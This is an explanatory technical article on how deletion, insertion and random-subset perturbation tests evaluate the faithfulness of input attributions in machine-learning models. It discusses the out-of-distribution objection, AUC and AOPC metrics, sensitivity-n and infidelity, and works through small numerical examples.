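# Deletion and perturbation tests of input attributions, and the out-of-distribution objection

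## What an attribution claims and how removing inputs tests it

An input attribution is a list of scores that divides the credit for one output of a machine-learning model among the parts of the input. Each scored part is called a feature, and it can be a pixel or patch of a photograph, a token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, a column in a table, or a passage that a search system retrieved for a language model. The score is a claim about how much the feature contributed to that output, from a lot (a high score) to hardly anything (a score near zero). Many methods also give negative scores to features that counted against the output. In a deletion or perturbation test, a researcher checks these claims by removing or altering the features with the highest scores, running the model again and recording how the output changes.

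An image classifier returns a probability for each of its possible labels. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ran theirs on a photograph of a small dog with a ball, and the most probable label was "pomeranian". The attribution for that output is a map laid over the photograph, and theirs showed that the dog's face was the region that mattered. For text, an attribution gives scores to words. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". For one message, the words that most influenced the decision included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic.

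Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, formally define an attribution for a model F at an input x as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to F(x) relative to a baseline x′. The baseline is a second input that stands for the absence of the features, such as an all-black image. They include it because, they argue, people who blame a cause always compare what happened with what would have happened without it. The choice of baseline can change the attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of a model that multiplies two numbers, with both inputs equal to 1. Although the model and its output stay the same, a standard method gives each input half the credit when the baseline is (0, 0) and gives all of it to the second input when the baseline is (1, 0).

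### Where the scores come from

Some methods use derivatives. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is how fast the output would change if the feature changed by a tiny amount. It can miss a feature that mattered. For example, if an output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, the gradient at an input of 2 is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to fix this. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies each feature's average by the difference between its input and baseline values, so that the scores add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′). Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image. It takes the maps of filter responses at one layer, weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map,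 and adds them into a single heatmap.

Other methods treat the model as a black box and feed it altered inputs. Occlusion covers one patch of an image at a time and records how far the output falls. Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME makes many copies of the input with random features missing and collects the model's output on each. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the coefficients as scores. RISE covers an image with thousands of random masks and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel was visible. The Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players, scores a feature by how much the output changes when that feature is added to the input, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. With d features, an exact calculation needs 2ᵈ evaluations, so in practice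 people estimate it, most often with SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

Many language models compute attention weights as part of their normal operation. These numbers set how strongly the model draws on each token when it combines information from several. Some researchers read them directly as attributions, but others dispute that reading.

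These methods often disagree. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Anyone who relies on an attribution therefore needs a way to tell good ones from bad ones.

### Faithfulness, and why there is no answer key

Faithfulness is how accurately an attribution reflects what the model used to produce its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. The newsgroup classifier shows how much the two can differ. The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class, so a classifier that relied on it could do well, and this one reached 94% accuracy on messages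 held back from training. Weight on "Posting" looks absurd as a reason to call a message atheist. An attribution that highlighted religious vocabulary instead would have looked far more sensible but would probably have been less faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case. They also warn against judging explanations by how much they help people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights show nothing about how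 the model made its predictions.

Researchers normally evaluate a model by comparing its outputs with known correct answers, but attributions usually have no correct answers to compare against. People asked to mark the important parts of an input mark what they would have used themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to mark what it used, nobody would need the attribution. Scores that count how many highlighted pixels fall inside a human-drawn outline of the object have the same problem. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) classes these scores as measures of plausibility.

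In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) tested attributions for a network that classifies handwritten digits. A 4 has a gap at the top, and a stroke there would turn it into a 9. Their attributions gave high scores to the blank pixels in that gap, and an answer key drawn around the ink would have marked them as mistakes. But when they altered the high-scoring pixels outside the ink, the network's score for the correct digit fell fast, which showed that the network had been using the blank space.

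Even full knowledge of a model does not always determine which attribution is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because the output equals that input at every point on the straight line from the baseline. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, because raising either input alone leaves the output at zero. They concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective". Attribution is easy when the model is simple enough to read the answer off directly. In a linear model, for example, each feature contributes its coefficient times its value.

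### Intervening on the input

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a heatmap as a set of claims about which parts of the input matter more than others, and researchers can test such claims by experiment. If the ranking is right, erasing the top-ranked words should change the model's decision, while erasing the bottom-ranked words should not. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which involves comparing two situations that differ in only one circumstance and putting any difference in the result down to that circumstance.

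The inference is easiest to defend when features contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind the use of heatmaps but don't endorse it. Suppose a review contains both "excellent" and "superb", and either word alone is enough for the model to classify it as positive. Removing just one leaves the prediction unchanged, but it would be odd to conclude that neither word mattered.

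The practice developed in stages. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their classifier was finding the object in a picture or relying on the surroundings, so they slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a photograph of a dog with a ball, covering the dog's face while leaving the ball visible changed the prediction from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest response in the network's top convolutional layer was to lettering on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on a wheel, so inspecting that layer alone would have been misleading. They illustrated the method with three photographs and used it to produce explanations rather than to check existing ones.

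Bach and colleagues applied the same kind of check to attribution scores, removing pixels in the order of their scores. Their attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output score backwards through the network one layer at a time while keeping the total constant. In the test, which became known as pixel flipping, they coded the digit images so that white pixels had the value −1 and black pixels 1. They then multiplied the highest-scoring pixels by −1 and tracked the network's output as they flipped more pixels. Averaged over all ten digits, the prediction for the true digit declined quickly, until another digit had a higher score. The decline was much slower when they started with the pixels whose attribution scores were closest to zero.

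That experiment was unusually well suited to pixel flipping for two reasons. Almost every pixel in the images is black or white, so flipping one yields another ordinary pixel value. The network had also trained on images with 10% salt-and-pepper noise (pixels turned black or white at random), so its training images already contained scattered wrong pixels. Bach and colleagues recognized that photographs would be harder. They remarked that a grey box might hide a flower well enough but would do little to mask a grey road or a koala's fur.

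Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) brought the idea to the language models of the time in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They erased words, single dimensions of the vectors that represent words, or units inside the network, and defined the importance of each as the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. On sentences from film reviews, "greatest" had an importance of about 9.5 for the most accurate of their three networks and 0.7 for the least accurate. Some words had negative importance, meaning that the network did better without them. One was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a sentence labelled strongly positive in the dataset.

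They also found that, with one widely used set of word vectors, a single dimension dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the network from scratch, a different dimension became dominant, and removing both did not reduce accuracy. A feature can be vital to one trained network even though a network trained without it can learn to replace it, so removing a feature from a fixed model does not measure the same thing as removing it and retraining.

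A grey square, a flipped sign and an erased word are all examples of a removal operator, a function r that takes an input x and a set of features S and returns x with those features removed. In the simplest version, r(x, S) replaces every feature in S with its baseline value and leaves the rest unchanged. A removal test measures the difference f(x) − f(r(x, S)), where f is the model's output and the attribution determines which features go into S. Covert and colleagues found 26 explanation methods that depend on removing features, including occlusion, LIME, RISE and SHAP. The shorter companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), uses a "subset function" to represent the various ways of removing features and concludes that methods can swap one way for another. A researcher can also change r in a test and get a different result with the same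 attribution and model.

Most models require a complete input, so an operator that removes a feature has to put something in its place. Suppose the left half of a photograph is painted black and given to Zeiler and Fergus's network, which was trained on 1.3 million photographs in a thousand categories. An unaltered new snapshot of a dog in a garden is in-distribution for this network. It resembles the training photographs, so the network's accuracy on similar pictures is a fair guide to how it will do. The half-black picture is out-of-distribution. Training did not fit the network's response to such images, and the usual accuracy figures don't cover them. The network still returns a probability for every label, and these add up to one, so if the probability of "pomeranian" falls, the total for the other labels must rise. If the dog stood on the left, "pomeranian" could fall because the network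 had relied on the dog. It could also fall because the long straight edge or the flat black area resembles something else, such as a television screen.

Both the feature and the operator affect how strange the altered input is. Deleting "bonehead" from the review above leaves an ordinary English sentence, but deleting "skip" from "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", another of Li and colleagues' examples, leaves a phrase that reads like an error.

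The main objection to deletion and perturbation tests is that the output may fall because the altered input is unlike anything the model was trained on, whether or not the removed features mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues had already stated this objection in 2017.

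## How deletion and insertion curves are computed

An attribution ranks all the features, so removing one set of them tests only part of the ranking. To test the whole ranking, a researcher can remove the features one after another, starting from the top, and plot the model's output along the way. This plot is a deletion curve. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds the features back in the same order. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed both curves as metrics in the paper that introduced the RISE attribution method. They scored each curve by the area under it (AUC). If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly during deletion, giving a small area, and rise quickly during insertion, giving a large one.

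### The procedure

For one input x with n features, the deletion test goes as follows.

1. Sort the features by attribution score, highest first, with a fixed rule for ties.
2. Choose a step size N, the number of features to remove at a time.
3. Run the model on the complete input and record its output for the class it predicts. Track that same class for the rest of the test, even if another class overtakes it.
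4. Replace the next N features with their baseline values, run the model again and record the output.
5. Repeat step 4 until no original features remain.
6. Plot the outputs against the fraction of features removed, join the points with straight lines and measure the area underneath.

For insertion, start from the baseline input and restore N original features at each step. Let Tₖ be the k highest-ranked features and r the removal operator. With a step size of one, the deletion curve has the value D(k) = f(r(x, Tₖ)) after k steps. The insertion curve has the value I(k) = f(r(x, S)), where S contains every feature outside Tₖ. The trapezoid rule then gives the areas:

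Deletion AUC = (1/n) · Σ ½[D(k−1) + D(k)], for k = 1 to n

Insertion AUC = (1/n) · Σ ½[I(k−1) + I(k)], for k = 1 to n

Some researchers compute the area under the curve by summing the model's outputs instead of using the trapezoidal rule. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, show that this changes the area by an amount that depends only on the curve's two end points. The end points are the same for every ranking, so the choice can't affect which ranking scores best.

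After step 1, the computation uses only the order of the scores. An attribution that gives one word 90% of the credit and another that gives it 40% get identical AUCs if they rank the words in the same order. The curves therefore don't test whether an attribution gives each word the right amount of credit.

Deletion curves with the same AUC can reach their lowest points after very different numbers of pixels have been removed. Hama and colleagues report a deletion AUC of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross and suggest reading it as the share of pixels that must be removed before the classifier "completely forgets" the bird. That reading is exact only if the probability stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0. If the probability declines gradually, it can reach its lowest point much later.

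### The original RISE settings

Petsiuk and colleagues tested two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, on the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and tracked the probability of the top class. For deletion, they set pixels to zero. For insertion, they started with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and replaced blurred pixels with the originals.

They chose different baselines because each caused problems in the other test. When they inserted pixels onto a plain canvas, the outline of the inserted region could look like an object. An oval patch, for example, might get a high probability of "balloon". Starting from a blurred image reduced this problem and raised the insertion scores of every method. In deletion, however, blurring removed too little, because a good classifier could often work out what was in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

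On ResNet50, RISE had a deletion AUC of 0.108 and an insertion AUC of 0.727. LIME had 0.122 and 0.694, Grad-CAM 0.123 and 0.677, and sliding-window occlusion 0.142 and 0.662. The methods ranked in the same order on VGG16. RISE had some advantage in the deletion test because it computes its scores by dimming pixels towards zero. The two metrics agree when averaged over many photographs, but they can disagree on a single input.

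### Area over the perturbation curve

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had already extended pixel flipping from black-and-white digits to colour photographs. They removed square regions in order of relevance, a procedure they called "most relevant first", and measured the area above the resulting curve. Starting from x⁽⁰⁾ = x, each step produces x⁽ᵏ⁾ by overwriting the k-th region of x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. After L steps, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is:

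AOPC = (1/(L+1)) · ⟨ Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩, for k = 0 to L

The angle brackets stand for an average over all images, and a large value is good. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) divides by the number of removals instead of L + 1. This only rescales the result, because the term for k = 0 is always zero.

For a single image and a complete removal, the AOPC is the original output minus the average height of the deletion curve, so it ranks attributions exactly as the deletion AUC does. But Samek and colleagues stopped after overwriting 100 regions of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, which altered 15.7% of each image, because they cared only about the order of the relevant regions. They repeated each run ten times to even out the randomness. With 5,040 images per dataset, two configurations took about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation.

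The test can also remove the least relevant features first. A good ranking then keeps the output high for as long as possible, because the features that matter go last. The area over the curve should therefore be small.

### A four-feature example

Suppose a model has four features, a, b, c and d, and computes f = 0.1 + 0.35a + 0.45bc. Each feature equals 1 when present and 0 when removed. Feature a adds 0.35, b and c add 0.45 only when both are present, and d has no effect. The complete input scores 0.9 and the empty one 0.1. Suppose the training data also covered all sixteen combinations of present and absent features, so no test input is out of distribution.

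| Order and test | 0 steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, a, c, d: deletion | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.2875 |
| a, b, c, d: deletion | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.3125 |
| b, a, c, d: insertion | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.4875 |
| a, b, c, d: insertion | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.5750 |

The first area, for example, is (½ · 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.1 + 0.1 + ½ · 0.1) / 4 = 0.2875. The order b, a, c, d is better on the deletion test, because removing b eliminates the whole 0.45 that b and c produce together. The order a, b, c, d is better on the insertion test, because b adds nothing until c is inserted. These are the best values that any order can reach on each test, and no order reaches both. The two tests therefore rank the faithfulness of the attributions differently, even though no input is out-of-distribution.

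Standard attribution methods also give different orders here. The Shapley values are 0.35 for a, 0.225 each for b and c, and 0 for d, which gives the best order for insertion. Occlusion gives drops of 0.35, 0.45, 0.45 and 0, so it ranks b and c above a. Occlusion removes features, as the deletion test does, but its order b, c, a, d has a deletion AUC of 0.375, worse than either order in the table, because removing c has no effect once b is gone.

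The best single feature to keep is a, with an output of 0.45, but the best pair is b and c, with 0.55. No ranking can therefore give the best set at both sizes. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) uses the term monotonicity for the property this example lacks, that the best set of each size contains the best set of the size below. When a model has this property, the ranking with the largest insertion AUC gives the best set at every size. The paper concedes that monotonicity is arguably unrealistic for many real models.

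### Insertion as removal in reverse

Insertion in the order a, b, c, d runs the model on the empty input, then on a, then on a and b, then on a, b and c, and finally on all four. Least-relevant-first removal takes away d, then c, then b, then a. It runs the model on the same five inputs in reverse order, so the area under the curve is the same. Hama and colleagues show that this holds for any two end points.

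Most-relevant-first deletion removes a first, leaving b, c and d, then c and d, then d alone. When k features are present, they are the top k under insertion and the bottom k under deletion, so the two sets match only when all features or none are present. The usual deletion test therefore never runs the model on only the top few features.

Møller and colleagues state that the insertion AUC equals 1 minus the deletion AUC if both curves use the same removal operator. In the example, this does not hold for the usual deletion curve. For the order a, b, c, d, 1 minus the deletion AUC is 0.6875, but the insertion AUC is 0.575. For b, a, c, d, the values are 0.7125 and 0.4875. The discrepancy arises because they define the deletion curve differently. Their text describes removing features in order of decreasing relevance, but their formula keeps the top n − i features after i removals, so the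 lowest-ranked features go first. The formula also subtracts the output from 1. The result is the insertion curve reversed and turned upside down, so it adds no information to the insertion curve, and the identity is true by construction under the trapezoid rule. Their own sums omit one end point of each curve, which leaves a small error that shrinks as the number of features grows.

A similar identity does hold for most-relevant-first deletion when every feature contributes independently. At each step, insertion has then added exactly as much to the output as deletion has removed, so the two AUCs sum to the output on the complete input plus the output on the empty one. In the example, that sum would be 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The actual sums are 0.8875 for the ranking a, b, c, d and 0.775 for b, a, c, d. The term 0.45bc causes the entire shortfall, which equals 0.45 times the distance between b and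 c in the ranking, divided by the number of features.

### Necessity, sufficiency and interactions

Early in a deletion curve, only the top features are missing, so a steep fall indicates that they are necessary for the output. Early in an insertion curve, only the top features are present, so a steep rise indicates that they are sufficient. In the example, b is necessary for half of the original output but can't produce any of it without c.

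Redundancy has the opposite effect. Suppose the earlier review with "excellent" and "superb" also has two filler words, and the probability of "positive" is 0.9 if at least one of the adjectives is present and 0.1 otherwise. If an attribution ranks the adjectives first and second, the deletion AUC is 0.4 and the insertion AUC is 0.8. If it ranks "excellent" first and "superb" last, the deletion AUC rises to 0.8, which is much worse, but the insertion AUC stays at 0.8. The insertion AUC doesn't reflect that the attribution missed the second adjective, because inserting the first had already restored the output.

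Deletion can likewise miss a ranking error when two features work only together. Moving c to the end of the order b, a, c, d leaves the deletion AUC at 0.2875 but cuts the insertion AUC from 0.4875 to 0.375. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) warn of a related problem. Attributions that measure how strongly the output reacts to small changes can give a pixel a high score even though the image contains the same information elsewhere.

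Hama and colleagues work out how interactions enter the insertion AUC. An interaction among several features counts only from the step at which the last of them is inserted. To maximize the area, all the members of a positive interaction should come early, and at least one member of a negative interaction should come late. This is why ordering features by Shapley value doesn't always give the largest AUC. Suppose that three features add 3, 2 and 1 to the output on their own, but the first two overlap and together add 1.5 less than their sum. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Summing the outputs after each insertion, without the constant contribution of the starting point, gives 11 for the Shapley order. Inserting the third feature before the second gives 11.5, because it postpones the overlap. Hama and colleagues conclude that the Shapley value and the insertion AUC weight interactions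 differently, not that either is wrong.

Single-point tests can conflict in the same way. DeYoung and colleagues' comprehensiveness score is the fall in confidence after removing the highlighted words, and their sufficiency score is the fall after removing everything else. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a four-feature model with a score of 20 on the complete input. Keeping only features 2 and 3 lowers the score by 13 points and keeping only 3 and 4 lowers it by 14, so 2 and 3 are the better explanation by sufficiency. Removing 2 and 3 lowers it by 15 points and removing 3 and 4 lowers it by 19, so 3 and 4 are the better explanation by comprehensiveness. Adding a feature never lowers the score in their model, so the conflict doesn't depend on erratic behaviour. They argue that a choice between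 such criteria should be justified by what the explanation is supposed to show. An auditor has reason to use deletion to find evidence that was necessary for a decision, and insertion to find a short list of evidence that would support the decision on its own.

### Step size, output scale and random rankings

A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so removing one at a time would take more than 50,000 model runs for a single curve. Larger steps need fewer model runs but ignore the order of the features within each step. If the four-feature test uses steps of two features, the orders a, b, c, d and b, a, c, d both get a deletion AUC of 0.3 and an insertion AUC of 0.475, so the deletion and insertion tests no longer disagree.

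Coarse steps distort the curve most where it is steep. De Marinis, Kaymak and colleagues (2025), in *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design*, studied models that outline objects in an image based on a few labelled examples, and removed pixels from those examples. On two of the models, the curve for their best attribution method reached 90% of its plateau once they had restored 1.0% to 6.2% of the pixels. Beyond that point the curves mostly fluctuated at random. A full curve took 75 model runs, so they also measured the accuracy lost when the model sees only the top 1% or 5% of pixels, which takes two runs. Møller and colleagues instead run the model at randomly chosen points along the curve. The average of those outputs is an unbiased estimate of the area under the whole curve, including the later part that De Marinis and colleagues' shorter measure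 leaves out.

The comparison between two rankings can also depend on whether the output is measured as a probability or a logit, the raw class score that a classifier converts into a probability. For a model with two classes, the logit corresponding to a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). Near 0 and 1, the probability hardly moves even when the logit changes a lot. Suppose two rankings both take the output probability from 0.999 to 0.001 in three removals, the first through 0.9 and 0.5, and the second through 0.998 and 0.3. In probabilities, the second has the smaller deletion AUC, 0.60 against 0.63. In logits, the first does, 0.73 against 1.79, because its first removal lowers the logit far more. The best possible order can still be the same on both scales. Hama and colleagues prove this for logistic regression, where the logit is a sum of independent contributions and ordering by Shapley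 value is optimal on either scale.

An AUC also depends on how easily the model's score falls when any region is removed. Samek and colleagues therefore plotted their results relative to a random ordering of the regions. Subtracting the random score doesn't change which method scores best on a given model and dataset, but it shows whether a method does better than chance. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored best on all three of their datasets, while gradient-based heatmaps did worse than the random ordering on one of them. The margins over random were much smaller on two datasets of cluttered scenes. Samek and colleagues suggest this is because almost every region in those scenes contains some evidence.

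Hama and colleagues prefer to subtract the area under a straight line between the end points, and *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) uses the same measure. This measure suits regression, where the output needn't end near zero, but the line matches the average random ordering only when features don't interact. In the four-feature example, the area under the line is 0.5, while random orderings average about 0.406 on both tests. The order b, a, c, d has an insertion AUC of 0.4875, which is below the line's area but well above the random average.

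Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, and Møller and colleagues combine the tests into one score, the insertion AUC minus the deletion AUC. The score is 0.2 for the order b, a, c, d and 0.2625 for a, b, c, d. It therefore favours the second order where the separate tests disagree, but only by weighting them equally, which the score itself does not justify. A proof by Hama and colleagues implies that random orderings average exactly zero on this score, whatever the interactions, provided both curves run between the same two inputs. With the RISE settings, which Møller and colleagues follow, deletion ends at a black image and insertion starts from a blurred one, so random orderings can average well above or below zero.

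## Tests that perturb random subsets: infidelity, sensitivity-n and faithfulness correlation

People often interpret the sizes of attribution scores as well as their order. If one column of a loan application scores 4 and another scores 2, they may conclude that the first contributed twice as much to the decision. Deletion and insertion curves can't check that conclusion, and each curve covers only one nested series of subsets, so most combinations of features go untested. The alternative is to remove many random subsets and compare each subset's summed scores with the resulting change in the output. Shanklin and colleagues call such tests "correspondence" tests, because the scores should predict or track the changes.

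In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) arrived at such a test after comparing two attributions for a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, while occluding one pixel at a time did not, perhaps because losing one of those pixels matters little while its neighbours remain. When they removed pixels in order of score, the output at first changed faster under the occlusion ranking, but after about 20 pixels it had changed more under Integrated Gradients. They argue that occlusion captures the effect of each pixel in isolation, while Integrated Gradients better captures the effect of many pixels together.

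### Sensitivity-n

Let aᵢ be the score of feature i, and let r(x, S) set the features in S to zero. An attribution satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every subset S of exactly n features,

Σ aᵢ (over i in S) = f(x) − f(r(x, S))

Occlusion satisfies sensitivity-n for n = 1 because each score is the drop in output from removing that feature. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline satisfies it when n is the total number of features, a property called completeness. Ancona and colleagues studied these two methods along with gradient × input, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which passes the difference between the outputs on the input and on a baseline backwards through the network. They prove that all five satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly, since a single score per feature cannot represent how features interact.

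They therefore measure how close each method comes. For a given n, they draw 100 random subsets of n features from an input and compute the Pearson correlation between the summed scores and the changes in output. They average the correlation over about a thousand inputs from each dataset and repeat this for n from 1 to about 80% of the features.

In their experiments on images and film reviews, occlusion did best at small n, but its correlation fell steadily as n grew. They recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or relevance propagation for effects that involve many features. On a very shallow network for classifying reviews, all the methods reached the maximum correlation at almost every n, because each word contributed to the output independently of its context. DeepLIFT failed on a recurrent network that multiplies signals together, and relevance propagation failed with some activation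 functions.

Correlation is a weaker standard than the equation. Suppose a linear model has three features that contribute 3, 2 and 1. The scores (30, 20, 10) have a perfect correlation, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation. The scores (2, 1, 0) do too, even though the third feature contributes, because subtracting 1 from every score lowers the sum for every subset of n features by the same amount, n. The correlation does test the relative spacing of the scores. With one feature removed at a time, the scores (3, 1.1, 1) have a correlation of only 0.89, although they would do perfectly on a deletion test, which uses only their order.

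Some later descriptions of sensitivity-n are wrong. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as occluding a random subset of important features chosen from the attribution ranking, but Ancona and colleagues drew features uniformly at random. *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (2023) correctly defines it as a Pearson correlation over subsets of size n. A correlation needs several subsets of the same size, but there is only one set of top n features for each n. Sampling from the whole input also tests the low scores, which a test of only the top features would leave out.

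### Faithfulness correlation

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use almost the same formula. They also correlate summed scores with changes in output over random subsets of a fixed size, but they report the result for one chosen size instead of across many sizes. They also allow any baseline value for removed features, such as the average in the training data. They caution that a random sample of subsets may give an inaccurate estimate.

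They compared six attribution methods on small neural networks trained on tabular data, averaging over several runs with at least 50 inputs each. They removed two features at a time on census records and on the Iris flower measurements, and SHAP scored best with either baseline (0.60 to 0.68). The Iris data has only four features, so each Iris correlation is computed from at most six different pairs.

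The results were much less stable on MIMIC, a collection of hospital records from which the network predicted sepsis:

| Method | 10 features, zero baseline | 10 features, average baseline | 20 features, zero baseline | 20 features, average baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Gradient | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
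| Gradient × input | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

A different method scores best in each column. With subsets of 20, the plain gradient scores worst under the zero baseline and best under the average baseline. DeepLIFT's score roughly halves under the zero baseline when the subset size grows from 10 to 20. SHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values, yet they score 0.31 and 0.59 in the first column. A published faithfulness correlation is therefore hard to interpret without its subset size and baseline.

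### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error, partly because a correlation is harder to optimize. They also allowed any random change to the input, not just setting features to a baseline. If I is the vector of amounts subtracted from the features, the infidelity of an attribution φ is

INFD(φ) = E[(Σ Iᵢφᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²]

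The sum is the change that the attribution predicts, the square bracket is the change that occurs, and E is the average over random draws of I. Lower infidelity is better, and the attribution now has to get the scale right as well as the proportions. In the linear example, suppose every feature has the value 1 and the test removes one feature at a time. The scores (30, 20, 10) then have an infidelity of 378, and the scores (2, 1, 0) have an infidelity of 1.

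Here φᵢ is a score per unit of change in feature i. Multiplying φᵢ by the amount removed gives the kind of contribution that SHAP and occlusion compute.

The formula also determines which attribution scores best. Write Δ for the actual change, f(x) − f(x − I). Infidelity is a quadratic function of φ, so its minimum lies where the derivative with respect to φ is zero:

E[I(Iᵀφ − Δ)] = 0, which gives E[IIᵀ]φ = E[IΔ]

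If the matrix E[IIᵀ] has an inverse, the unique optimum is

φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[IΔ]

This is ordinary least-squares regression without an intercept, with the perturbations as inputs and the output changes as targets. Yeh and colleagues instead write the change Δ as I multiplied by the average gradient on the straight line from x − I to x, so the optimum is a weighted average, over many baselines, of the gradients that Integrated Gradients uses.

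Different choices of I turn the optimum into familiar attributions:

- Suppose I changes one feature at a time by a tiny amount ε. The best score for that feature is then Δ/ε, which approaches the gradient as ε shrinks.
- If I sets one feature at a time to zero, the best prediction for each feature is the drop it causes, which is its occlusion score.
- If I always replaces the whole input with the same baseline, there is only one equation to satisfy. Any attribution whose contributions add up to the total change is optimal, however it divides the credit.
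- Suppose I zeroes random subsets, and a subset of k out of d features has a probability proportional to (d − 1)/[C(d, k) · k · (d − k)], where C(d, k) is the number of subsets of that size. The optimum is then the Shapley value, leaving aside the dispute over how to define it when features are correlated. The weight becomes infinite at k = d, which forces the contributions to add up to the total change.

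### An example with two features

For the model f = x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 1), where removing a feature means setting it to zero, removing x₁, x₂ or both lowers the output from 1 to 0. If the test makes each of these three removals equally often, the optimal scores satisfy 2φ₁ + φ₂ = 2 and φ₁ + 2φ₂ = 2, which gives (2/3, 2/3). The table compares these scores with (1, 1), which occlusion and the gradient both give, and with the Shapley values (1/2, 1/2).

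| Attribution | All three removals equally often | Single features only | Both features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| (2/3, 2/3) | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

In the first column, for instance, the scores (1, 1) predict both single removals correctly but predict a change of 2 for the pair, so the average squared error is (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/3. The Shapley values predict the pair correctly but are off by 1/2 on each single removal, which gives (1/4 + 1/4 + 0)/3 = 1/6. The optimal scores are off by 1/3 on every removal, which gives 1/9.

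Which attribution scores best depends on the perturbation distribution. Suppose the test removes the pair some of the time and splits the remaining removals equally between the single features. The Shapley values then beat (1, 1) if the test removes the pair more than one time in five, and lose if it does so less often. If the test only ever removes the pair, the Shapley values get a perfect 0, but so does any attribution that sums to 1, including (1, 0) and (100, −99). The (2/3, 2/3) attribution is never perfect in this example, and its scores add up to 4/3 although the total output is only 1.

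The function is known everywhere, so nothing here depends on how a model reacts to out-of-distribution inputs. A deletion curve couldn't distinguish the three attributions, because each gives the two features equal scores. Sensitivity-n couldn't either, because removing either feature alone has the same effect, and a correlation is undefined without variation.

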